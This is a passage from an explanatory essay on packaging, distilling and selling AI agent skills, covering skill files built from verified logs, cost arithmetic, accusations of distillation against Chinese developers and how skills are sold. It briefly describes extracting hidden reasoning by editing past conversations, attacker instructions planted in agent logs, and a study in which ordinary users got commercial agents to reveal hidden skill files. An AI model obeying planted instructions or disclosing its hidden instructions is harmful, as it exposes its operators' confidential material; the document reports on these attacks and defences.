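| Writing programs that operate everyday apps | 68.5 to 92.7 | 4.5 to 18.8 | 97.3 |
| Office operations under written policies | 27.7 to 49.9 | 8.4 to 11.4 | 52.8 |

The cheaper models improved in all 26 comparisons. But they were doing the same tasks that Opus had already done, and most of the benefit came from tasks that Opus had solved. At the bank, the gain was 17.0 points on tasks that Opus passed in all four attempts and 0.6 on tasks that it never passed. The skill files also include the names of the bank's tools, some of which end in a number nobody could guess. Part of the gain may therefore come from being given these names rather than from being taught a skill, though it would still be useful to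 a firm whose tasks recur.

There is less evidence on new tasks. In the household simulation ALFWorld, Zep's software compiled files from a small model's own runs, and the same model then did similar chores in rooms it hadn't seen. With the files, its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% when its prompt contained one fixed example, often of a different chore, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when the example matched the chore. An earlier experiment on office operations held back 152 tasks for testing. Four of its comparisons showed gains of 3.9 to 5.3 points, and the rest showed no clear effect.

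*SkillSmith* (Jiang, Xie and Tang, 2026) reports a similar result with a different system. A large cloud model attempts training tasks, gets scores from an evaluator and writes a skill file. A small model on the user's device then tries the tasks with the file, and the large model revises the file based on the failures. With the finished file, the small model did about as well as leading cloud models on everyday app tasks, and on one set it needed 9.9 actions per task instead of 36.1.

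Before building the system, Jiang and colleagues examined 36 of the small model's failures and traced 33 to missing knowledge of the apps' rules and procedures. In one, the app displayed a password as asterisks, so the model searched for it elsewhere even though its program could already read it. Adding general written guidance fixed 26 of the 33. In this setting, most of what the small model lacked could be put into words, which counts against the saxophone comparison.

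### General knowledge and checked experience

Differences in what the writer knew explain the apparent contradiction between these results. The changes below were measured on different benchmarks, so their sizes aren't comparable, but their direction is informative.

| What the writer had to go on | Tested by | Change from no skill files, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The task and its files, before any attempt | Li and colleagues | −11.5 to −8.1 |
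| A task description, without the web | Wang and colleagues | −1.4 |
| The task in progress, with no chance to test | Bek and colleagues | +0.5 |
| Web sources, compared with one another | Wang and colleagues | +19.9 |
| Successful runs that a verifier had confirmed | Chalef and colleagues | +4.5 to +18.8 |

An instance that writes a skill file from general knowledge gives the next instance little that it doesn't already have, since both run on the same weights. The file may also turn a guess into an instruction, which the next instance follows more confidently than it would have followed its own guess. A file adds something only if it contains information from outside the model, such as an unexpected error message, a manager's correction or the Geological Survey's preferred formula.

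The EvoMoSkill experiments support this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the files in every condition, but they helped reliably only when it could learn from practice runs and test its changes.

### From a log to a working skill

Zep's system goes through five stages, which are easier to follow with the insurer's claims as an example.

1. Trace. The harness logs each attempt, including every tool call, its result and the reported outcome. For a burst pipe, the log would contain the claim form, both repair quotes and the payment.
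2. Verification. Someone or something other than the agent confirms the outcome. A manager might approve the settlement, or a program might confirm that the payment matches the invoice. An agent's own report of success isn't enough to support a new skill.
3. Drafting. A model proposes a new skill file or a change to an old one. It must cite logged events for each claim and replace the customer's name and address with placeholders.
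4. Review. A second model checks each claim against the cited events and compares the draft with existing files. Ordinary code confirms that the citations are real, and scanners look for personal data and for instructions that an attacker may have planted in the log.
5. Admission. The system publishes the file automatically, or waits for a person to approve it if the customer prefers.

After admission, the system keeps score. It ranks each file in searches partly by a weight,

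*w* = (*k* × *n*/(*n* + 1) + *s*) / (*k* + *t*),

where *n* is the number of separate tasks that support the file, *t* the number of later uses with a confirmed outcome, *s* the number of those that succeeded, and *k* a constant that sets how much the original evidence counts. Suppose *k* is 10. A file drawn from a single claim starts at 0.50. If nine of its next ten uses succeed, it rises to 0.70, and if only three succeed, it drops to 0.40.

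People no longer write anything in this process, but they still decide who or what may act as a verifier, and what score counts as success when results arrive from other software. A person must also approve sharing a file with another part of the organisation. Zep doesn't test draft skills by running them, because it would need each customer's tools and login details. Customers who want such a test have to build it themselves. Jiang and colleagues' system needs someone to supply the training tasks and the evaluator.

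Automatic review also misses things a person might notice. In one group of app tasks, some asked for songs the user had liked and downloaded, and others for songs the user had liked or downloaded. Zep's software kept only one of the two rules, and two of the nine combinations of model and effort did worse with skills than without. An insurer could have the same problem, because many of its rules differ by a single word.

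The verifier is usually the hardest part to find. A program can check whether an address matches, but deciding whether an insurer was right to refuse a claim may require a manager's judgement, or an ombudsman's decision a year later. A verifier also checks only results, so if an instance needlessly phoned the claimant twice but still settled the claim correctly, both calls might end up in the skill file.

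The insurer's managers checked the first 1,000 decisions anyway, so those claims come with verified outcomes at no extra cost. Once the instance settles small claims alone, the managers stop checking and the insurer gets no more verified experience. To keep learning, the insurer would have to keep paying managers to review a sample.

### What AI companies spend on experts

Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies' spending shows how costly packaging is. The companies buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces that score a model's work automatically, to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make this preparation pointless, or they won't, which would mean that AI that can replace human workers isn't close.

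Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote of "billions of dollars" going to PhDs, doctors and other experts for questions, example answers and records of their reasoning. Millidge compared this to the era of expert systems, when programmers turned specialists' thinking into code by hand. *SkillsBench Review* reports that the experts who worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, earned about $95 an hour. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for about 10.5 million hours, or nearly 6,000 people working full-time for a year.

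One reply Patel considers is that the companies only need to train an automated AI researcher, and a million copies of it will then solve the problem of learning from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could do this, and adds that nobody needs to teach a model PowerPoint to automate AI research.

The other reply is that it is cheaper to teach a skill once in training than to have every customer's instance learn it again. Patel accepts this for common tools like browsers but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. His example is a biologist who studies slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at dinner with the biologist said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that it isn't worth building a training process for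 the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

The reply about cost explains the spending better than Patel allows. A skill in a model's weights serves every customer from the first day. A company would pay experts for that even if each instance could learn the skill by itself in a week, because customers would rather not wait. The spending is therefore good evidence that ready-made skills are valuable, but weaker evidence about the cost of packaging what an instance has learned at one firm.

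The macrophage story is better evidence on that point, though later results have partly superseded it. Zep's software and SkillSmith produced useful skills without retraining the model that used them, which also fits Lambert's view that models mostly lack the right material in a form they can read. However, both systems needed a verifier, and the biologist may be the only verifier in their own laboratory.

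### When packaging pays

Whether a skill is worth packaging depends on how often someone will use it. Let *W* be the cost of writing the file, *T* the cost of testing it and *U* the cost of upkeep over its life. If there are *n* uses and each saves an amount *v*, packaging pays when

*n* × *v* > *W* + *T* + *U*.

The saving per use has two parts. If the file raises the success rate by *d*, a failure costs *L* to put right, and the file adds *e* to the cost of running the agent, then

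*v* = *d* × *L* − *e*.

SkillsBench supplies real values for *d* and *e*, but the other figures here are assumptions. Suppose each failure costs $50 in staff time to fix, and writing, testing and a year's upkeep take eight hours each at $95 an hour. Those 24 hours of work would cost $2,280.

| Model and harness | Rise in success rate, in points | Change in running cost per task | Saving per use | Uses needed to break even |
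|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 in OpenHands | 8.4 | −$8.68 | $12.88 | 178 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 15.8 | −$0.06 | $7.96 | 287 |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 18.2 | +$1.53 | $7.57 | 302 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 4.1 | +$0.07 | $1.98 | 1,152 |

Opus 4.8 breaks even soonest because it needed much less computing when it had the files, although they improved its success rate by only 8.4 points. Li and colleagues averaged running costs only over runs with a recorded price, so these savings are approximate.

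Automating the writing of skill files would still leave much of the labour in packaging, because people would have to do the testing and upkeep. If a program writes the file at almost no cost, GPT-5.5 breaks even after 191 uses instead of 287. If the job also already has a reliable verifier, which makes testing nearly free, it breaks even after 96.

Upkeep can take the most work over time, partly because firms change models. In *EASE*, Xiong and Tan (2026) trained separate programs to maintain skill files for different models, and each worked best with the model it had trained with. Their solution is a single program that edits the files to suit a model's observed behaviour. Across three benchmarks, it ended with at least a third fewer files and better results than the alternatives. The insurer would still have to update a file whenever its own policies changed, and a file for a rule that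 changes every month may never be worth the work.

Copying helps to cover these costs because the skill gets used more often. If the insurer's 500 copies each settle 1,000 claims a month, a rule that applies to one claim in 1,000 gets used 500 times a month. With savings like GPT-5.5's, it would pay for itself within weeks. Packaging one manager's preference for two-line summaries would never save enough to cover 24 hours of staff time, so the insurer should leave that preference in the saved notes, which cost almost nothing.

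A rare skill can also be worth packaging if failure is expensive enough. Suppose one kind of subsidence claim comes up once a year, a wrong refusal costs the insurer £20,000 in court, and a good file would cut the chance of that mistake from 50% to 25%. The file would save £5,000 a year on average, which is more than most files cost. It would also be one of the hardest to produce automatically, because the insurer has only a handful of past cases to learn from and even fewer to test it on.

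## Acquiring a skill from another model's outputs

To copy an instance, attach an adapter or install a skill file, a firm needs something that the skill's owner holds. A rival insurer might be able to acquire the skill without it, by sending claims to the first insurer's AI system and training its own model to make the same decisions. This is called distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) so that the student acquires the teacher's abilities. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distil their models. By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were arguing about this too.

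### Matching probabilities and matching text

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual procedure for reasoning problems. A developer collects questions with known answers and has the teacher write out a solution to each. The developer discards the solutions that end in a wrong answer and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For agents, the training examples can be full records of actions and results.

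The number of examples can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these examples.

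A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The original form of distillation, which Hinton and colleagues published in 2015, trains the student to match all of these probabilities. If *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) the student's, the loss at one step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

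KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)],

summed over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. *BRIDGE* (2025) calls this white-box distillation, because the student's trainer needs the raw scores from which the teacher computes its probabilities. In practice, trainers often soften the probabilities first, which makes them more even so that the student also learns from the teacher's less likely choices.

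A closed model usually returns only text. The student's loss is then −ln *q*(*w*), where *w* is the token that the teacher actually wrote, so the loss is small when the student also considered that token likely. This works because the teacher's text is a sample of its probabilities. If the teacher draws each token from *p*, the average loss over many answers is

−Σ *p*(*v*) ln *q*(*v*) = H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*).

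The entropy H(*p*) measures how unpredictable the teacher is. Training the student can't change it, so the only way to reduce the average loss is to reduce the same KL divergence as before.

A student needs more queries to learn the same thing from text than from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that, for one kind of claim, the teacher has a 70% chance of writing "surveyor", 20% of "quote" and 10% of "pay". A student with access to the probabilities gets all three numbers at once. With text alone, it gets one word per answer and would need perhaps 1,000 answers to similar claims to see the words appear roughly 700, 200 and 100 times. If the developer discards wrong answers, the student learns only what the teacher does when it is right.

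The practical advantage of text is that any student model can train on it, whereas matching probabilities normally requires both models to split words into the same tokens. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert prefers to call the text-only method "training on synthetic data", but most people now call both methods distillation.

The student's owner needs permission or some other way to send the teacher many queries, money to pay for them, chips for training, and a student with enough general ability to learn from the answers. The student's owner doesn't need the teacher's weights or help from the teacher's owner. A common base model matters for adapters and for most subliminal learning, but the student and teacher don't need one when the student learns from meaningful text.

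### How much ability passes over

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, it also released versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that it had trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their percentage scores on two sets of maths problems (AIME is the harder) and on GPQA's science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
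| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on the harder AIME. Someone who tested it only on easy problems would conclude that it had acquired nearly all of R1's mathematical skill.

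Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens of text. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the text would cost $40,000, and training would be extra. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the computing needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, and by much more for a single narrow ability. It doubts that this is enough to offset a competitor's tenfold advantage in computing power.

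The training method can matter as much as the teacher. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, by several methods, using only text from GPT-5.2. The best method raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths exam, from 24.2% to 65.0%, while another raised it only to 27.5%. With the best method, the model gained less than 2 points on each of three tests outside maths, though it had already scored above 80% on two of them, which left less room to improve.

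That best method is on-policy, meaning that the student learns from its own attempts. On long tasks, a student that only imitates the teacher's work may never have seen how to recover from its own mistakes. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured the difference with a student that could consult a stronger adviser during training but not during testing. The student succeeded at 59.8% of tasks when the lessons from those consultations were used to score its own attempts, 55.4% when it imitated the responses, and 47.5% without the distillation step.

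Researchers disagree about whether a stronger teacher is always better. In *SOD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion weights, trained with the standard on-policy method, did worse with a teacher of 14 billion weights than with one of 4 billion. The problem disappeared when the researchers made steps with unreliable teacher guidance count less in training. In *ActionOPD* (2026), the stronger of two teachers produced better students at both student sizes, 4 and 8 billion weights. A very small student probably needs more careful training to benefit from a very capable teacher.

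Some qualities of the teacher's work also transfer better than others. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with under a billion weights to summarise and label text. Students of a teacher that reasons before it answers scored 75.1 for their summaries, compared with 56.9 for students of a similar-sized teacher that doesn't. But they were no more faithful to the source. An insurer's student model might learn to write a convincing explanation of a decision while getting the facts of the claim wrong.

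A model can easily pick up another model's working habits, but those habits may not help it succeed. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a coding model with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the student had picked up every type of action the teacher used. But the student's successful runs shared only slightly more of the teacher's patterns of tool use than its failed runs did (20.4% versus 19.3%).

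Distilled skills can generalise beyond the tasks used in training. The four students in *ActionOPD* improved by an average of 3.3 to 6.9 points on benchmarks they had not trained on. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used distillation during a model's initial training on general text. In one case the student became 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data but 1.6% better on unfamiliar text. How widely a skill generalises probably depends on how varied the questions are, and a developer who wants to copy one skill cheaply has an incentive to ask mostly about that skill.

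### The accusations against Chinese companies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of harvesting Claude's outputs through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers went through resellers. In June it accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in a letter seen by Reuters. According to the Reuters story carried by Euronext, the alleged campaign lasted about six weeks and used almost 25,000 accounts.

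| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Not broken down in the Reuters story |

Anthropic says it identified the first three from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. But other American companies have made similar reports. According to Just Security, Google documented attempts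 to extract Gemini's abilities, and Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024.

Three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) endorsed the accusations in an advisory on 8 September 2026, which named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs excludes the cost of the data the company took. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing ordered them.

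A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. A US official told Reuters that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue to align Congress, the government and the AI companies behind one agenda.

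Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China likewise found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities taken from American models. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations disputed this to Reuters, calling distillation one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

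How much distillation helps probably varies between companies, because the amounts of data they collected differ so much. Lambert judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve a model meaningfully. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, had used a set of 20 billion tokens for a similar purpose. Lambert still didn't consider distillation a crucial factor, partly because outputs from a given teacher sometimes make a student worse for reasons that researchers can't predict. Lambert made this assessment before Alibaba was accused of a campaign larger than the other three combined.

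*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, disputes Washington's view on technical grounds. It argues that distilled text mainly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason this way without a teacher's examples, though less efficiently. The post also compares distillation to Western companies' spending on human experts, and argues that Chinese companies could hire experts too but find it cheaper to query a model.

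This objection is strong against the idea that Chinese progress would stop without American models, but weaker against the idea that distillation has saved Chinese companies a lot of time and money, which the post more or less concedes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution took a middle position in testimony to Congress, calling the campaigns serious but noting that Chinese companies have published real innovations in efficient model design, which American researchers recognise (Chan, 2026). Settling the matter would require training the same model with and without the American data, and no company has published such a comparison.

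### What the law and the contracts forbid

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the three agencies called it a legitimate technique but objected to the fake accounts, the disguised traffic and the evasion of providers' controls.

Most of the restrictions come from contracts. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from training competing systems without permission. A customer who breaks the terms can lose their account and may face a claim for breach of contract. But enforcement has been selective. Lambert recalls that American academics and small developers worried about these clauses in 2022 and 2023, but that no provider took action against them.

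Governments have so far done little about unauthorised distillation. In June 2026, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that US export controls didn't cover it. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property, according to KEYT. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. In November, Hansen (2026) urged Congress in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which was still pending.

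Contract terms forbid a Western developer to train a competing model directly on Claude or GPT, but the developer may freely learn from many Chinese open-weight models, some of which may contain abilities taken from Claude or GPT. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose makers learned from Moonshot's Kimi. Hsiao (2026) writes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that several prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models.

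### Defences and what they cost honest users

The most valuable text for a student is often the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so providers now tend to hide it or show only a summary. Xu Chao (许超) reports an experiment by Anthropic in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese report on the company's defences. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%, so hiding the full reasoning made Claude's outputs less useful for training, but they were still useful.

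Providers also look for suspicious patterns. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for help with data analysis from hundreds of coordinated accounts probably come from a distiller, even though any one of them would be unremarkable. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that label requests, to block attempts to extract hidden reasoning. It puts tighter limits on accounts that keep trying, and since late September it has charged for some blocked requests. It has also stopped new accounts from editing Claude's side of a past conversation, which distillers had used to extract the reasoning.

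Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. That figure refers to reasoning text, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so distillers may still collect plenty of ordinary answers. The estimate also can't include extraction that Anthropic didn't notice.

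The defences against distillation also burden honest customers. Some developers have to rewrite software that edited past conversations. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but a business that sends a million requests a month could have several hundred blocked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that the business may have to pay for those blocked requests. Start-ups, universities and security researchers face stricter identity checks because distillers had posed as them.

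The US agencies recommended a more troubling defence, in which a provider subtly alters its answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that any wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. For an insurer that relies on the model to settle claims, a refusal is much less dangerous than an answer deliberately made slightly wrong.

Anthropic says that turning away distillers' traffic, which came to trillions of tokens, also cost it meaningful revenue. Distillers can move to a less careful provider, which then gets the revenue. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to prevent entirely while the best models remain on sale to developers.

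### What a rival can learn from the insurer's service

Suppose the insurer sells decisions at £1 each, and a rival buys 10,000. For £10,000, the rival gets examples from a system that cost the insurer £100,000 to supervise through its first 1,000 claims. The rival can fine-tune an open-weight model on the examples, or ask an agent to read a few hundred and write the rules it infers in a skill file. The file would be easier to check than the fine-tuned model, and the rival's staff could remove any rule that conflicts with their own policies.

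The rival would learn simple rules quickly. To find the £5,000 threshold for a surveyor, it could submit claims that differ only in amount, halving the range each time. Ten such claims would locate any threshold below £10,000 to within £10. If the claim form names the repair firm, one claim per firm would also reveal which contractors the insurer trusts.

Rare exceptions are harder to learn. If a case like claim 412 comes up once in 1,000 claims, the rival's 10,000 examples would contain about ten, which may be too few for the student to learn what they have in common.

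The rival would have most trouble with decisions that depend on something it can't see. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) studied this problem with images, using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher saw only the relevant part of each picture, which raised its accuracy from 50.6% to 77.2%. A student can learn from such a teacher what to answer once it has a close-up view, but not when it needs one or where to look. Similarly, if the insurer's instance checks a private record of contractors' past work, the rival sees some claims skip the surveyor for no visible reason, and its student may learn to skip surveyors at random.

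The rival would also copy the instance's mistakes, unless its own staff check the examples first. When the insurer changes a rule, the student would keep applying the old one until the rival buys new examples.

The insurer could detect a rival that submits ten claims identical except for the amount, but it could hardly detect one that submits its own real claims, because honest customers do the same. The rival can also benefit without training a model, since employees who read the decisions every day will learn many of the rules. (Marwala makes a similar point about chatbots in United Nations University's *The Hidden Technology Transfer in the Age of AI Conversations*, where ordinary users carry prompts and answers from one company's model to another's.) The insurer could slow the rival down by returning only "pay" or "refuse" without reasons, but honest customers need the reasons to explain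 refusals to claimants.

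## Selling skills on open markets

If rivals can work out the insurer's skill by buying its decisions, the insurer may prefer to sell the skill openly. The price it can charge depends partly on what kind of good a skill is.

A good is non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep non-payers from using it. A surveyor's time is rival and excludable. A film on a subscription service is non-rival and excludable. Street lighting is non-rival and non-excludable, since it benefits everyone who walks past, whether or not they paid.

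The insurer's file on water damage is non-rival, because fifty companies could follow it at once. But the computing power their agents need to follow it is rival, and so is any commercial advantage the file gives. If the insurer wins customers by settling burst-pipe claims in a day, it will win fewer once every competitor does the same. Whether the skill is excludable depends on how the insurer sells it.

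### Arrow's information paradox

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why information is hard to sell. Any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost, so a single sale can end the seller's monopoly. Buyers also can't judge information before they see it: "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has it for free.

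A short skill file fits this description almost perfectly. Suppose a rival's manager asks to read the insurer's five steps before paying £500 for them. After two minutes, the manager knows the steps and has no reason to pay. The paradox is weaker for the rest of the folder, because the manager could learn that a script compares repair quotes with local prices without learning the prices themselves.

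Sellers can hide the content until the buyer pays, but Arrow expected buyers to respond by offering only the average value of similar information. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that this drives away the sellers with the most valuable information. Suppose equal numbers of files are worth £30, £300 and £900 to a buyer who can't tell them apart. The average is £410, which may be too little for someone who can write a £900 file. Without those files, the average drops to £165, and authors of £300 files may leave too. The effect is probably weaker than in the market for used cars, because someone who sells a file still has it and can sell it again. A low price discourages people from writing good files more than it discourages them from selling files they have already written.

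AI buyers might avoid the paradox because they can forget. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) tested this in a simulated marketplace where agents inspected information on a buyer's behalf and forgot it if they decided not to buy. Buyers got better results when their agents could inspect the information. The rival could similarly have an agent read the insurer's file and recommend whether to buy it, then delete the session.

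But the insurer would have to trust the rival to delete it, or both would need a neutral company to run the agent. That company could also test the file on fifty of the rival's old claims and report only the scores, and the rival would learn more from these than from a reading of the file. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) examines a further complication. Choosing what information to buy is itself a decision that more information could improve, so the buyer's agent may need to inspect other offers, such as reviews of the file, before it can judge the file itself.

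### Four things a seller can offer

The insurer could sell an adapter instead of a file, let other firms use an agent that it hosts, or sell finished decisions and compensate buyers for mistakes.

| What the insurer sells | What the buyer can copy | What the insurer must maintain | Who usually bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill file | Everything | Nothing, unless it promised updates | Buyer |
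| Adapter | All the numbers, which need a matching base model | A new version for each base model | Buyer |
| Access to a hosted agent | The answers and whatever they reveal | The model, tools, rules and servers | Buyer |
| Settled claims with liability | The decisions and whatever they reveal | The same, plus a complaints process and money for losses | Insurer |

Selling a skill as a file makes it easiest to deliver but gives the seller the least control afterwards. AgentKit Works, which sells skill files, advises against most subscriptions in *How much should AI agent skills cost?* because a downloaded skill keeps working after the customer stops paying. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a marketplace where an agent can buy a skill on its own for as little as half a cent. The agent then runs the skill with its own login details and never pays the marketplace for it again.

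An adapter is harder to pass on in a useful form than a skill file. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, classes skill files as readable and portable between models, and adapters as neither. A buyer can't check an adapter's rules by reading them, so the paradox takes a different form. Even a buyer who has the whole adapter can't tell what it is worth without running tests. If the base model is open-weight, the buyer can copy the adapter for anyone else who runs the same version. If the adapter only works inside a closed model hosted by the seller's partner, the buyer is in effect paying for access.

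Hosting a skill makes it easier to exclude people who don't pay, because the seller can cut off their access. The company skills.md offers more than 200 skills that run on remote servers (*API-based skills for agents*). It has a free plan and a $10 monthly plan, and charges separately for premium runs. But hosted agents sometimes reveal their instructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, tested three commercial agent systems and found that an ordinary user could often get them to disclose hidden skill files. Defences greatly reduced the leaks, but a thief needs to succeed only once. If a filter stopped 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one leak in 100 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

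A seller can reduce this risk by moving the important steps into code that the model never sees, but this doesn't prevent imitation, as distillation shows. *Daydreaming* (2026) argues that a provider's real loss comes from someone obtaining a portable substitute for its service, whether or not the substitute resembles the original file. It recommends giving less precise outputs and watching for customers who adapt each query to the previous answer.

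A seller who sells results and pays for any failures avoids most of Arrow's paradox, because the buyer doesn't need to judge the skill in advance. But this liability is difficult to price when copies of one agent make every decision. In the earlier example, 500 copies have a 2% chance of sharing a misunderstanding that causes 2,500 wrong decisions in a month. If each wrong decision costs £300 to put right, the expected loss is £15,000 a month, or only 3p on each of 500,000 claims. The actual loss, however, is either nothing or £750,000, so a small seller could charge a fair price and still go bankrupt.

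Liability can also make the buyer careless. Arrow noted that fire insurance weakens the motive to prevent fires, and that insurers respond by covering only part of the loss. A rival whose losses the insurer fully covered might stop checking that claimants had sent complete documents, so a sensible contract would make the rival bear part of each loss. The rival would probably also still answer to its own regulator, whatever the contract said.

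### What the law protects

A seller can use copyright, trade-secret law and licences to make it harder for people to use a skill without paying. Courts have hardly begun to apply these rules to skill files, but the general principles leave large gaps in protection.

Copyright covers the wording of a file and the code of its scripts. Under the TRIPS agreement, which binds most countries, it doesn't cover ideas, procedures or methods of operation. A rival would probably infringe copyright by copying the insurer's page word for word, but probably not by reading it and writing its own page with the same £5,000 threshold, which may be the most valuable part. In the United States, copyright also requires a human author, so a file that an agent compiled from its logs without human editing may have no copyright. Whether copyright covers the numbers in an adapter is also unsettled.

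Trade-secret law can protect the threshold itself if its secrecy makes it valuable and the insurer takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The insurer can still share the file with buyers who agree to confidentiality, but it loses the protection if it publishes the file in a public registry. In the United States and the EU, the law generally allows rivals to work out a secret by studying a product they acquired lawfully, unless a contract forbids it.

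A licence is the seller's permission to use the skill, usually with conditions such as a ban on resale. A buyer who accepts the licence is bound by it, but a stranger who finds a leaked copy hasn't agreed to it, so the insurer would have to rely on copyright or trade-secret law. Many skills have open-source licences that allow anyone to copy and even sell them. GWU OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from the open-source office at George Washington University, describes a successful example in which a physicist adapted a professor's skill for editing scientific prose, kept the licence and recorded where the new version came from.

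*SkillCODER* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 47,094 skills on ClawHub, the registry for the agent OpenClaw. Nearly 7,000 were exact copies republished under other authors' names, and about a fifth of the catalogue were near-duplicates. Some licences permit such copying, so these copies were not necessarily infringements. But ClawHub didn't track where skills came from, so a buyer had no reliable way to identify the original.

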